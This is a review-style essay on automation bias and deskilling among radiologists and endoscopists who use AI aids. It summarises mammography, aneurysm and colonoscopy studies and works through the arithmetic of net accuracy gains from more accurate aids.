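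The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. When the program had missed a cancer, readers paused on 0.44 places per second with AI and 0.47 without it. That is about one fewer pause in a 30-second reading, which seems too small a difference to explain most of the missed cancers. A change in judgment probably mattered more, as the recordings of readers using CAD suggested. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little experience with AI, so they may not yet have learned what this program tends to overlook.

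Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found that radiologists detected fewer cancers overall when they used AI. Swedish radiologists read mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 without, in pairs and with consensus discussions, first unaided and later with a commercial AI program. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The radiologists recalled 23 fewer women with cancer and 71 fewer healthy women.

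In the original screening, radiologists had read the same mammograms with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. The high share of cancers in the experiment evidently made its readers quicker to recall patients, and the AI, which was calibrated for ordinary screening, partly reversed this. An ordinary clinic has few such needless recalls to remove, so neither the gain nor the loss is a good estimate of what would happen there. Both experiments still support the prediction that readers will miss more of the cancers the software misses, but the size of this effect in routine work is unknown.

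### Experience and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest differences in clinicians' accuracy between right and wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

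| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice according to Inside Precision Medicine, rated between five and six of the 12 misleading cases correctly, compared with between two and three for the inexperienced radiologists.

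Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gaps in the table don't measure the effect of relying on suggestions. If the 12 cases were difficult, radiologists would have misrated some of them anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated and had a high error rate. The experiment is good evidence that experience doesn't fully protect readers from wrong suggestions, but it doesn't reliably show how often a working program would mislead them.

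An experiment by Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan gave similar results with six radiologists and 200 mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. When the suggestions came first, the radiologists followed 36.1% of the wrong ones. The two least experienced followed 41.7% and the two most experienced 30.0%, a difference of seven decisions out of 60.

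When the AI's suggestion came after the radiologist's own reading, it still led to a wrong revision in 33.9% of cases, little better than when it came first. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), nevertheless recommends reading first as the easiest protection available. Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates, but they always came in the third reading of the same mammograms, so familiarity with the cases may also have helped.

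Other experiments contradict the prediction. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

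*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a breast-imaging simulation in which wrong estimates misled doctors early in their residency but not advanced residents. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes work outside imaging in which an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did.

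Experience may protect readers better against false alarms than against misses. An experienced reader can inspect a marked spot and recognize it as harmless, but has nothing to inspect when a mark is missing. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, with more than three times the measured bias of the very experienced group. Taib's readers, who were experienced, resisted false marks but missed many more of the unmarked cancers. A direct test would need to give the same readers both kinds of error and compare the results by experience level.

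### Why a more accurate aid can still bring a net gain

*Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, an article on automation bias in medicine, argues that more accurate systems may increase the bias because readers trust them more. Even if that is right, the average result can still improve, because errors also become rarer. If, hypothetically, each miss by a newer aid did four times as much harm as a miss by an older one, the total harm from misses would still fall if they were less than a quarter as common.

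| | Older aid | Newer aid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers marked | 80% | 95% |
| Change in sensitivity on marked cancers | +2 points | +2 points |
| Change in sensitivity on unmarked cancers | −8 points | −32 points |
| Net effect on sensitivity | 0 | +0.3 points |

The older aid's misses (0.2 × 8) and the newer aid's (0.05 × 32) each lower readers' overall sensitivity by 1.6 points. The newer aid has the better net effect because it marks more cancers, and its marks help readers detect them. If readers also trusted its correct marks more, and gained 5 points on those cancers, the net effect would be a gain of 3.2 points. But if it marked only 90% of cancers and the gain on marked cancers stayed at 2 points, the net effect would be a loss of 1.4 points.

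In the extreme case of complete deference, a reader copies the software every time and so has the software's accuracy. The net effect is then the software's accuracy minus the reader's own. In the Norwegian data, a first reader who did this at the matched threshold would have lost 0.3 points of sensitivity. At the five screening services, copying would have found about 1.8 more cancers and led to ten more recalls per 1,000 women. With the American program's "elevated risk" category, copying would have lowered sensitivity by 14 points and doubled recalls.

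Jessie Gommers, who led the eye-tracking study of mammogram readers, told the Radiological Society of North America that the risk of wrong information from AI is relatively low because AI can match radiologists. That is reasonable for the average patient, but a radiologist who copies an equally good program loses the benefit of having two different observers.

In the Norwegian data, radiologists had found 949 of the 1,254 cancers at screening, or 76%. The software gave its top score to 122 of the 305 they had not found, and a lower score to 69 of those they had. If all 122 were visible, radiologists who added them to their own finds would find 85% of the cancers. Radiologists who recalled only women with top scores would find 80%, but they would miss 69 cancers they had originally found and would recall about 9% of healthy women.

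### The Swedish screening trial

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the clearest contrast with CAD's record in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either screening in which AI chose single or double reading and marked suspicious areas, or standard double reading without AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The large studies of CAD in American clinics had found more false alarms or no improvement in accuracy.

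The difference in interval cancers was less clear, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, which met the trial's standard for showing that AI was not substantially worse. These rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Combined with the reported sensitivities, those counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it.

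AI-supported screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Because participants were assigned at random, both groups should have had roughly the same number of cancers. The other group may have had many similar cancers that remained undetected until the next screening. If so, the 6.7-point gain understates the improvement, which is Levman's objection to the CAD studies. Some of the extra cancers may also have been ones that would never have caused harm, and finding those is no benefit.

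The types of cancer detected are somewhat reassuring. CAD had mainly increased diagnoses of DCIS (cancer still confined to the ducts), but in the Swedish trial sensitivity rose for invasive cancer and not for DCIS. The women screened with AI also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer interval cancers that had grown beyond the smallest size category (38 versus 48), although the researchers reported these counts only descriptively.

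The reported outcomes describe the women and their cancers, so they can't show which radiologists did better or worse. They also don't separate the effect of the marks from that of choosing how many radiologists read each case. The gain held across age groups and levels of breast density, but radiologists could still have found fewer of the cancers that the software missed. Suppose the software missed 10% of cancers, and the share of those that radiologists found fell by 32 percentage points. The share they found of the other 90% would have had to rise by 11 points to produce the overall gain of 6.7 points. No change on the missed cancers and a rise of 7.4 points on the rest would produce the same overall gain.

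Differences between readers may also matter. Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists toward that of breast specialists, which matches the CAD finding that less able readers had more to gain. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that radiologists differed in how readily they dropped a correct recall after wrong AI advice, and that the type and number of signs of cancer in the image also made a difference. These results support the prediction of hidden losses, but nobody has yet shown such a loss within the Swedish average.

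### Unaided work after exposure to AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' work without AI before and after they began using it. Neither the trial with radiologists nor the studies of CAD and ECG software made this comparison. In colonoscopy, the AI marks possible polyps on live video of the colon. Four Polish centers began using it in late 2021, with the software switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done on the "off" days in the three months after.

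The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before their centers introduced AI and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). This change approximates U1 minus U0, but the study had no comparison group of centers without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed.

The patients examined afterward were also slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower, though detection of advanced adenomas did not fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the paper did not explain in detail how patients came to be in each group. It also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which strongly affects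 what they find.

Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose an ability. They may instead have formed a habit of searching less carefully when the software was on, and kept to it on days when it was off. Patients would be worse off either way, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost ability.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measurements needed to separate reliance from skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

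| Doctors | Before AI (U0) | With AI (A) | After AI was removed (U1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between the doctors, the inexperienced group's unaided rate was almost the same at the end as at the start. That comparison did not adjust for differences between patients, who were older in the last phase and so more likely to have polyps. The experienced group's unaided rate did not change significantly either, though a fall of about five points is still consistent with the data. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the Polish effect might be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work on others.

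This is evidence against rapid, lasting deskilling, but the experienced doctors were a weak test. They found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose practice. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning, and after more than a year of extra practice their unaided rate might have been higher if they had never used AI. Three of them also performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen's team cites a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady and the best detectors improved, but in that study, too, the software's effect is hard to separate from ordinary learning.

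The Norwegian results support the prediction that aided accuracy is a poor guide to unaided skill. For inexperienced doctors, the rate with AI was about three points above the later unaided rate, while for experienced doctors it was slightly below.

A fall in unaided performance would also inflate the software's measured benefit in trials. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 points. If using AI had made the doctors in those trials six points worse at unaided examinations, only about two of the 8.1 points would be a gain over their earlier performance. Zhou observed that checking this would require finding out, for each trial, whether the doctors who examined the comparison patients had already been using AI.
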